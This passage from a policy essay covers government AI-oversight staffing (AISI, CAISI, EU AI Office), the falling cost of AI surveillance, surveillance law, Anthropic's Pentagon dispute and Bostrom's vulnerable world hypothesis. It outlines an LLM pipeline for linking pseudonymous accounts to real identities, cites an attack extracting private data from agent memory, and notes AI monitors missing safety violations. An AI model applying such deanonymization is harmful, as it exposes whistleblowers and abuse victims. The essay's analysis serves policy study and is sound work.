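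The Office is nevertheless growing. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary answer that it had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in August in the two units responsible for safety and compliance. About 40 more are due in 2027, if the budget allows. That would bring the two units to about 110 people, but Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200.

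The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By June 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and was offering £230,000 or more for a co-leader, according to its job advert *Chief Research Officer*. The advert for its director, published at the same time, offered no more than £162,500.

The American institute, CAISSI, has six teams, and at the end of September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all of them as "not hiring at this time". Money is one likely reason. The Institute for Progress put CAISSI's budget at about $15 million and the full cost of one employee at about $350,000, so the budget would cover about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. It estimated that CAISSI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had assigned to it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration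 requested $28 million for 2027, up from $11 million in regular funding. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole by about 14%.

### How AISI recruited anyway

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people through fair and open competition, which is slow. The law also allows exceptions, and AISI asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for a new kind of exception. The Commission approved a class of appointments in advance instead of approving each one separately. AISI could hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role, provided that each passed through technical and behavioural interviews and that AISI regularly reported whom it had appointed. After AISI kept to these conditions, the Commission let it hire more people this way.

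AISI also offers work that is hard to find elsewhere. Its staff get access to frontier models before release, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish, and their findings reach the prime minister's office. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, whereas CAISI takes only US citizens.

Other governments can copy the hiring rules fairly easily. The Civil Service Commission has already extended its approach to other British organisations. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory with the flexibility of a private organisation. The main objection to the hiring rules is that open competition exists to stop officials from hiring their friends. AISI's interviews and reporting guard against this, but the reporting only works if a regulator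 has time to read the reports.

Early access to models is harder to copy, because developers have to grant it. That access is one of AISI's main attractions for researchers, and the White House interrupted it in September. AISI has also hired people away from other governments, including at least two who left the EU's AI Office in 2025. If every government copied AISI's methods, some governments would just be competing for the same people.

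The results so far favour AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. This is only moderate evidence that AISI's testers are better, because CAISI may report its findings in secret.

### What the United States lost

NIST, CAISSI's parent organisation, lost more than 700 posts in the first year of Trump's second term. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, leaving 289, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). In March 2025 the government also closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software.

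The laboratory's checks on encryption products show the effect of such losses. NIST staff go through hundreds of pages of test documents before federal agencies can trust a product, and the last 30 checks took an average of 348 days. The programme's manager, David Hawes, said the queue had shrunk from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months "in spite of the loss". NIST wants to cut the process to days by automating parts of it, but Hawes suggested that this would be difficult with so few people. Setting up automation takes skilled staff, so an agency that loses them first may not be able to replace them with software.

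CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the administration had ousted Collin Burns, an AI researcher, in April after four days as head of the institute. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would still work for the government, but the institute would have to replace them while new models keep arriving.

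### Moving between the companies and the state

Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the dismissal on the administration's hostility to the company. Whatever the reason, a government that rejects everyone who has worked at a frontier developer will have few experienced candidates left. AISI, by contrast, has hired people from these developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become AISI's chief scientist, though he has since left that post.

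People who have trained frontier models know where to look for problems, but they may be lenient towards former colleagues or still own shares in the company. The prospect of a future job can bias them more than these existing ties. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists an AISI head of testing appointed for 24 months, and someone on such a contract may soon be hoping for work from the companies whose models they are testing. Secondments can create a more direct conflict, because secondees usually expect to return to the employer that sent them.

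Governments can limit conflicts of interest among staff hired from AI companies by keeping them away from their former employer's models, requiring them to sell their shares and making them disclose any talks about a new job. METR disclosed such talks in its study of Anthropic. Borrowing people from universities avoids much of this problem. A team of a hundred can reassign work when someone has to stay away from a company's models, but a team of five may have only one person who understands cyber tests, and if that person came from OpenAI, nobody could run those tests on OpenAI's models.

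Secondments and fixed-term jobs helped Britain's AISI build a technical team within two years. The Institute for Progress is less hopeful about them in the United States, where it counts temporary assignments among the "piecemeal solutions" that would not be enough even for a minimal version of CAISSI. Temporary jobs also do little to help an institution retain knowledge, because people who leave after two years take most of what they have learned with them.

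### Does a government have to use AI to oversee it?

A government could itself use AI to make up for some missing staff. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that it has little choice but to do so.

Vaintrob cites evidence that the US government uses AI less than the private sector does. For example, private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department also accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that do most of the regulating. Vaintrob expects the gap to widen, because companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. Faster progress also means the same delay sets an agency further back. If AI improves twice as fast as before, an agency that is always one year behind misses what used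 to be two years of progress.

Companies that use AI can act faster and produce more material than officials can follow by hand, so more and more of what these companies do will escape supervision. An agency that puts off using AI may also have to adopt it after a disaster, when there is little time for testing and the systems are more dangerous.

In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that was a large advance in autonomous hacking. Weeks later, the American cyber defence agency CISA still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress. CISA is responsible for defending the country's power grids and water systems, so it needed to know what the model could do.

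Vaintrob recommends adopting AI in some agencies first, including NIST, CISA and the office that enforces export controls, rather than everywhere at once. Agencies should be able to reuse each other's security approvals, so that a product vetted for one doesn't have to start from scratch at the next. They should also hire technical staff, put their data in order and test AI before using it where mistakes are dangerous. Vaintrob also wants teams of outside experts ready to join the government in an emergency, and private or foreign institutions that could take over some oversight if the US government proves incapable of it.

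An overseer that relies on AI may come to depend on the companies it oversees. Suppose an agency uses Anthropic's Claude to read the safety reports of every developer, including Anthropic. Anthropic could raise the price or withdraw the service during a dispute. The model's assessments might also favour Anthropic in ways nobody at the agency would notice. METR was already in a mild version of this position when it used Anthropic's models, free of charge, to analyse Anthropic's data.

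Vaintrob warns that reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it. Proposed remedies include separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it, and keeping staff who can take over if a system fails. An agency could also use one developer's model to check another developer, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but reading incident reports rarely requires the best model available.

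Using a second model doesn't remove errors that both models make. In AISI's evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known safety violations when it reviewed transcripts. If a second model missed the same share independently, only about 4% would get past both (0.19 × 0.19). But models learn from much the same text and probably overlook many of the same things, so the true figure would be higher. People therefore need to check a sample of what both models passed.

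Regulators have begun to use AI in their own work, with mixed results. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and employees soon told CNN that it had invented studies. AISI's red team builds AI systems that attack the safeguards of other AI systems. This use suits the technology better because a tester can check whether an attack worked, whereas a summary of a drug trial is harder to check without reading the trial.

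Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests requiring an official to approve any high-stakes decision that an AI system recommends. This is sensible only if the official has time to examine each recommendation, because someone who has to review 300 a day will end up approving nearly all of them.

Vaintrob is right that overseers will need AI to handle the volume of material, but the argument that they need it for judgement is weaker. An agency can question a developer's risk report without AI if it employs someone who understands the report. Hiring that person should come first, because they can also tell whether the agency's own AI is working.

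### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments will never employ a hundred AI researchers, and they don't all need to. The EU's smaller members already share the AI Office, its scientific panel and a board through which national authorities exchange technical knowledge. Malta, for instance, doesn't have to repeat the AI Office's evaluation of a frontier model. Other groups of countries could do the same, though they would first have to agree on who pays and whose experts get the jobs.

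Free tools help countries that have no such group. With Inspect, AISI's software for running tests, a few engineers can run a published evaluation on any model they can download or reach through a paid service. If the model is open-weight, they don't need the developer's permission. They can also test for things that foreign institutes probably won't, such as whether a model gives safe medical advice in Chichewa or can break into the payment system local banks use.

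Inspect doesn't provide the computing power for large tests or access to models before their release. If all institutes use the same tests, they will miss the same problems, and developers will learn what to prepare for.

Britain has offered to fill some of these gaps by sharing AISI's expertise with other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain has often helped other countries set up similar bodies, but they also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. If 50 governments asked for help with the same new model, AISI would do better to write one good report than to answer each separately. AISI would also need the developer's consent to share confidential findings, and if the White House cut off its access again, countries that relied on AISI would lose their information too.

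A health minister can't learn from a foreign report which hospitals run the software that a new model can attack. Somebody in the country has to know that and be able to get the software updated. A government that can afford only five specialists should therefore put most of them in its cyber defence agency and its purchasing office, and leave testing frontier models to others.

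## What happens to privacy when AI makes watching people cheap, and how can a society prepare?

The AI that helps an agency review thousands of pages of safety reports can review a population's private messages just as easily. Few legislators anticipated this when they wrote today's privacy laws. At the time, watching someone took so much paid work that police could follow only a few suspects, and nobody needed a law to stop them from following a whole town.

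### The price of following a car

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it would cost the FBI to track one car around the clock for 28 days, valuing an agent's time at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
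| GPS device fixed to the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

GPS tracking cost 770 times less than the five-car team, because agents only had to fit and remove the device. A month of data from the cheapest phone company cost as much as 36 minutes of an agent's time.

The essay responded to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. All nine Supreme Court justices found that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but they disagreed about why. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani turned this into a rule of thumb that if a new technique cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less, it violates a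 reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment should restrict it.

Critics can object that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficiency, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits to match. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Gradual change is a bigger problem, because the rule compares each technique only with the previous generation. If five successive techniques each cost a third as much as the last, none would trigger the rule, although together they would cut the cost by more than 99%.

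The estimates also leave out the cost of reviewing what the police collect. That hardly matters for one car's route, but messages and footage used to need a person to read or watch them, and AI removes most of that cost.

### Reading a million people's words

Suppose a government can obtain 10,000 words a day from each of a million people through their messages, emails, posts and transcribed calls. At 250 words a minute, it takes 40 minutes to read one person's words and about 667,000 hours to read everyone's. That is an eight-hour day's work for about 83,000 people, slightly fewer than the roughly 91,000 full-time staff of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, in 1989. At $50 an hour, the readers would cost about $33 million a day.

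The same text is about 13 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output. At those prices, reading everything costs $13,000 a day, and writing a 100-token note on each person adds $500. The total is about 1.4 cents per person a day, roughly 2,500 times cheaper than paying the human readers.

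The government still has to get hold of the text and act on the results. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning an attack, and the model flags 90% of them along with 1% of everybody else. Detectives would have to investigate 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the people they investigated would be innocent.

The arithmetic is different for a government looking for its critics. If it has 50,000 critics, the same model flags 45,000 of them and 9,500 other people, so about five in six of the people flagged are critics. A government that wants to intimidate people may not mind the errors. Cheap AI surveillance is therefore more useful for political repression than for preventing rare crimes.

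### Faces and gait

Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. In 2018, NIST tested 127 programs on 26.6 million photographs of about 12 million people. The best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Most of the pictures were police photographs, which show the face from the front in good light. In 2019, NIST reported that some programs falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

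Facial recognition is less accurate with poor images. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a program matched his driving licence photo to blurred footage of somebody else.

Software can also recognise people by their gait, from further away and even when their faces are covered. One standard test uses films of 124 volunteers walking, shot from 11 angles. In 2019 a program called GaitSet identified 95% of them in ordinary conditions but only 70% when they wore coats. A crowded street is harder still. Gait is therefore more useful for following someone from one camera to the next than for picking a stranger out of a million people.

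AI can also search video by description, for example to find everyone in a red jacket who entered a particular clinic. Much of the footage comes from cameras that private citizens bought. *Surveillance deputies* (2023) describes how owners of Ring doorbells were automatically enrolled in an app for sharing videos of "suspicious" activity with people up to five miles away. A city that decides against public cameras may still have a dense network of private ones, and the police regularly seek data from such devices.

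### Guessing traits from ordinary text

People reveal a lot in writing without meaning to. Someone who complains about waiting to make a hook turn, an unusual way of turning at junctions, probably lives in Melbourne. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models pick up such clues. They used 520 real Reddit profiles. People had labelled the profiles by hand with eight traits, including age, income, birthplace and relationship status, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

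"Beyond Memorization", a 2023 paper, tested whether language models could infer personal details, such as where someone lives and how much they earn, from their Reddit comments. The first guess of OpenAI's GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time. Models did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. Removing names and other obvious identifiers with software did not prevent models from inferring these details.

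*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* points out that people can make the same guesses, so AI mainly speeds up an existing risk. Since people labelled the profiles, the score shows how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. It can't show whether a model notices things that people miss. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

Researchers have since turned to AI agents, which may remember their users from one task to the next. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of one AI system's security and privacy, cites an attack that recovers private information from an agent's memory by sending the agent queries. It also cites work on how the skills an agent learns can retain sensitive details of earlier conversations. People who are careful about what they publish may tell an assistant about their illness or their debts, so an agent's memory can reveal more than a public profile.

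### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Many people write under a pseudonym and assume nobody will bother to find out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers knew who these users were because all had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to summarise each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web.

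The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the other 87, so about 90% of its identifications were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a skilled investigator might have needed hours.

Lermen and colleagues also built a cheaper system for comparing large sets of accounts:

1. A model extracts clues from each person's posts, such as jobs, places, interests and habits of writing.
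2. The system turns the clues into lists of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one.
4. The system estimates how confident it is, and gives no answer below a chosen level.

With that level set so that 99% of the system's matches were right, the system linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profiles. An older method without language models linked 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the third step, since the system linked only 4.4% without it. Matching people across Reddit's film communities was much harder, and the system found only 2.8% of those matches.

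Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 67% is probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since the people in this test had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They also tried the agent on real interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

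Even a success rate of a few per cent is serious for someone with a violent former partner. It also threatens one of the ways overseers learn about AI developers. An engineer who sends an anonymous warning about a model reveals details of their work, and the employer has both a language model and years of the engineer's messages to compare with the warning.

### What wider use could achieve

Cheap surveillance also has benefits. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in public places and compared them with a list of wanted people. The force reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts, although eight of the false alerts involved Black people. Police in Delhi reported in 2018 that face recognition had identified nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. At borders, the same technology can check that a traveller matches their passport,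 which is easier than finding one face among millions.

Some defenders even argue that mass searches by computer can be less intrusive than ordinary police work. A detective who follows the wrong man for a week, for example, learns about his marriage and his health. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) describes searches designed to avoid many of the usual harms of mass surveillance. London's system works somewhat like this, because it immediately deletes the data of anyone who is not on the list.

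A government that uses AI to filter surveillance data chooses the filter and can change it. A city that has installed cameras to find kidnappers can use the same cameras to find people who attended a protest by changing the list of people to look for. Police investigating serious crime can also use the EU's border system, which began registering the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors in October 2025.

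The crime writer Charles Fain Lehman has argued that cameras everywhere would deter crime and so bring fewer people into the criminal justice system. The Cato Institute (2026) replied by imagining such a camera outside Lehman's own home, recording each delivery and the times his children leave for school. There is some evidence for deterrence. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues, covering 40 years of research, found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them, a useful but modest gain. Most of the studies were of ordinary cameras, so they provide little evidence about the extra effect of AI.

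### Chilling effects

People who think they may be watched can stop doing things that are legal, which is called a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after that month. Views had been rising, but they suddenly dropped by roughly a fifth and then continued to decline.

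Interest in terrorism also changes with the news, so this evidence is only suggestive. A 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided that problem by reminding a randomly chosen group of its 255 participants about government monitoring. The reminder made some of them less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

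Nobody has shown how much AI adds to this chilling effect. It could add a lot, because Wikipedia's readers in 2013 could tell themselves that no analyst had time to look at them, and AI makes that a poor reason to feel safe. The effect also depends on what people believe, so a government that promises not to read their messages has to let outsiders check that it doesn't.

### Banning particular uses

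A society can prohibit some kinds of surveillance however cheap they become, as the EU's AI Act has done since February 2025. The Act bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans software that infers people's religion, politics or sexual orientation from their faces or bodies, and software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

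The Act also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A country that wants to use an exception must pass its own law. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

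These bans have large gaps. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, so it leaves out the intelligence services. Police can search recorded footage under looser rules, so they can trace protesters the next day even if they could not identify them live. The ban on inferring people's politics covers inferences from biometric data but not from writing, which Staab and colleagues used. Europe's general data protection law restricts inferences from writing, but it also has exceptions for security.

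### Warrants and bought data

To get a warrant, police must persuade a judge that they have a good reason to search a particular person's property or data. Each application takes officers time to prepare, so requiring warrants limits how many people they can watch, even when AI makes surveillance easier. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get several days of a phone's location history from a phone company.

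American agencies can often avoid needing a warrant for data by buying it. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, and an agency can buy from them like any other customer. Before AI, the agency would have needed many analysts to make sense of the data. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate never voted on it.

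Courts could also require a warrant for the analysis itself. Some American police forces have Real-Time Crime Centers, which combine feeds from many cameras. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that using AI to analyse this video is already a search under *Jones* and *Carpenter*, because it allows long-term tracking. If courts agree, police will need a reason to look up where someone has been, even when they lawfully own every camera. The question is unsettled and may take years to reach the Supreme Court.

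### American foreign-intelligence law in December 2026

The largest American dispute over searching data the government already holds concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant.

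Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it. Collection continues because a special court reportedly approved it in March for one year, and the law lets such approvals stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not get such orders for anywhere near 350,000 people.

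The administration and the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want Congress to renew the law before the new members arrive in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose a renewal without major reforms, such as requiring a warrant for searches about Americans. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

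The government mainly argues that the programme is too valuable to interrupt. It says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. CSIS's *Section 702* argues against requiring a warrant on the grounds that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. An FBI agent investigating tax fraud, for example, doesn't need a warrant to get the suspect's tax returns from the tax office. The special court has ruled four times that searching the collection is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

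The best reply is that people know they are sending their tax returns to the government, whereas an American who emails a cousin abroad doesn't know that an agency is keeping a copy. The FBI has also misused its access, making more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including some about protesters, journalists and political donors, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Even a strict warrant rule would not protect foreigners, because the proposals cover only searches about Americans.

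### Who checks the intelligence services

Ordinary courts rarely see what intelligence services do, so special supervisors do most of the checking. In the United States, the court that approves Section 702 collection also reviews the rules for searching it. In Britain, a judge must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them.

The American record suggests that such supervision can work, though slowly. The court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread", and Congress passed stricter approval rules in 2024. The FBI's own count of its searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The true figures may be much higher, because, as Goitein (2026) told Congress in January, the FBI has failed to track all its searches. Supervisors can also lose their independence. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three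 Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with too few members to function fully.

AI will make counting searches a poor way to supervise them. An analyst who once typed a name into a database may soon ask an agent to find everyone in it who seems sympathetic to some cause. That could count as one search or as a million. Supervisors will need complete logs of what the agents opened, the right to test the software with their own questions, and staff who can run those tests. A rule that treats each person an agent reports on as a separate search would keep the count meaningful.

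### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that makes AI can refuse to supply it even for legal uses. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and in March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

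The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters have no say over Anthropic's terms of use, just as they have none over an industry board. The department also feared that the company might disable its software during an operation, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

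Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, but called mass domestic surveillance by AI "incompatible with democratic values" (reported by Common Dreams). The best argument for refusing to permit "any lawful use" is that the phrase includes everything legislators have not yet thought to forbid. An agency that may lawfully buy location data on millions of Americans could lawfully use Claude to work out which of them attend a mosque.

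Two courts have ruled on separate designations under different laws. On 27 August a judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The judge did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). The Pentagon also remains free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

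On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but this designation stands for now. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

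Neither ruling decides whether the government may use AI for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's refusal can't settle that, because the Pentagon can use a more willing supplier or run an open-weight model. A company's terms can delay a use of AI and draw attention to it, but only a law binds every supplier and agency.

### Keeping less data, and keeping it unreadable

An agency can't buy, demand or steal data that nobody has kept. Companies can therefore protect people by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, and European law already requires them to keep no more than they need. Data from a seemingly harmless device can later be used against someone. The Social Science Research Council recounts a case in which prosecutors used data from a man's pacemaker against him after he described escaping from a burning house.

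Deleting data has drawbacks, since doctors need old records and detectives sometimes use old data to solve old crimes. AI companies also keep conversations partly to detect misuse. Data brokers are in the business of keeping as much data as possible, so voluntary restraint will achieve little without fixed time limits and fines.

Encryption protects data that people do want to keep. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company in between can't read the message even if a court orders it to. When a grand jury demanded information about an account from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the dates the account was created and last connected. By contrast, a court can make Apple hand over photographs, emails and backups when Apple holds the keys. But a person who holds the only key can lose the data by forgetting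 a password.

Even when messages are encrypted, many services still record who contacted whom and when, and a model can infer friendships and habits from those records. Encryption also doesn't protect messages if the phone is compromised, or if the user pastes a private conversation into a chatbot that runs on a company's servers. Models that run on the phone avoid this last problem because the text stays on the phone. They are weaker than the largest models, but good enough to summarise messages or sort photographs. Their makers still have to make sure that the phone does not send the summaries elsewhere.

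### What a society can prevent, and what it has to live with

A society can still prevent much of the loss of privacy, because a lot of surveillance depends on future decisions. Legislators can stop agencies from buying location data, limit how long camera footage is kept, and require a warrant to search it. These measures work best if they pass before the databases exist, because once a police force has used a system to solve a few murders, few politicians will want to switch it off.

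A society can do much less about what is already public. Nobody can recall twenty years of forum posts, the photographs that companies have copied, or the open-weight models that can analyse both. Lermen and colleagues used only ordinary models, web search and public text, and a foreign government or a stalker can do the same regardless of the law in the victim's country. Forums can slow down mass copying of their archives and let users delete old accounts, but neither measure removes copies that others have already made.

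For this part of the loss, it is sensible to reduce the harm that follows when someone finds out. Laws against dismissing whistleblowers or refusing tenants because of their religion still work when an employer or landlord learns the secret from a model. Shelters can teach people fleeing violence which details give away a new address. Organisations that receive anonymous reports can ask only for the facts they need and remove identifying details before passing the reports on. A model can identify an author from a job, a town and a hobby as well as from writing style, so changing the style of a report is not enough.

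## Does overseeing AI itself require more surveillance?

AI developers hold a huge new collection of private writing, and overseers have a reason to want them to keep it. If a customer uses a frontier model to plan an attack on a hospital, the evidence is in the conversation. A careful attacker may split the job into twenty harmless-looking requests over several days, and nobody can recognise the plan without comparing them.

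For such reasons, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It later softened the rule to let companies store the data on their own servers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much broader case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If they had needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, anyone could have destroyed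 a city.

His argument runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
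3. Stopping all invention is unrealistic. Secrecy, deterrence and controls on materials would each fail against some black balls.
4. A general defence therefore needs far more effective policing, far stronger global governance, or both.
5. A discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so some of this capacity would have to exist beforehand.

Only the first of these statements is the hypothesis. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

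Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing could look like. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building it. He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason for more surveillance and leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. As first steps, he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

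Watching citizens would help only against dangers that individuals can cause. It would not stop two states from racing to build a weapon, and Bostrom thinks it could even make such conflicts worse. Reading customers' chats would not slow a race between AI developers either.

### Abuse, false alarms and whether black balls exist

A government could turn the system against its opponents. If it could watch everyone, it could break up any strike or opposition party before it got started, and might never lose power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and calls a system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in panic after a disaster. That is possible, but the next government would inherit the careful system and could still misuse it.

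False alarms would be an even bigger problem than in the search for 100 plotters among a million people. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everybody else would miss about 80 plotters worldwide and flag about a thousand innocent people for each plotter it caught. Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

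Other critics question Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that inventions build on one another, so researchers could map the dangerous branches of technology in advance and avoid them. This would be better than waiting for a disaster, but a map of easy ways to kill millions would be dangerous too. Bostrom describes the same dilemma for the physicist Leo Szilard, who could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions without telling them why.

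Ćirković also suggests that repression creates some of the people it is supposed to catch. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Bostrom's own reasoning also makes it less important than it sounds. Nobody knows whether a black ball would take one willing person to set off or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere within *k* orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people prevents disaster in about

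log₁₀ 2 / *k* ≈ 0.3 / *k*

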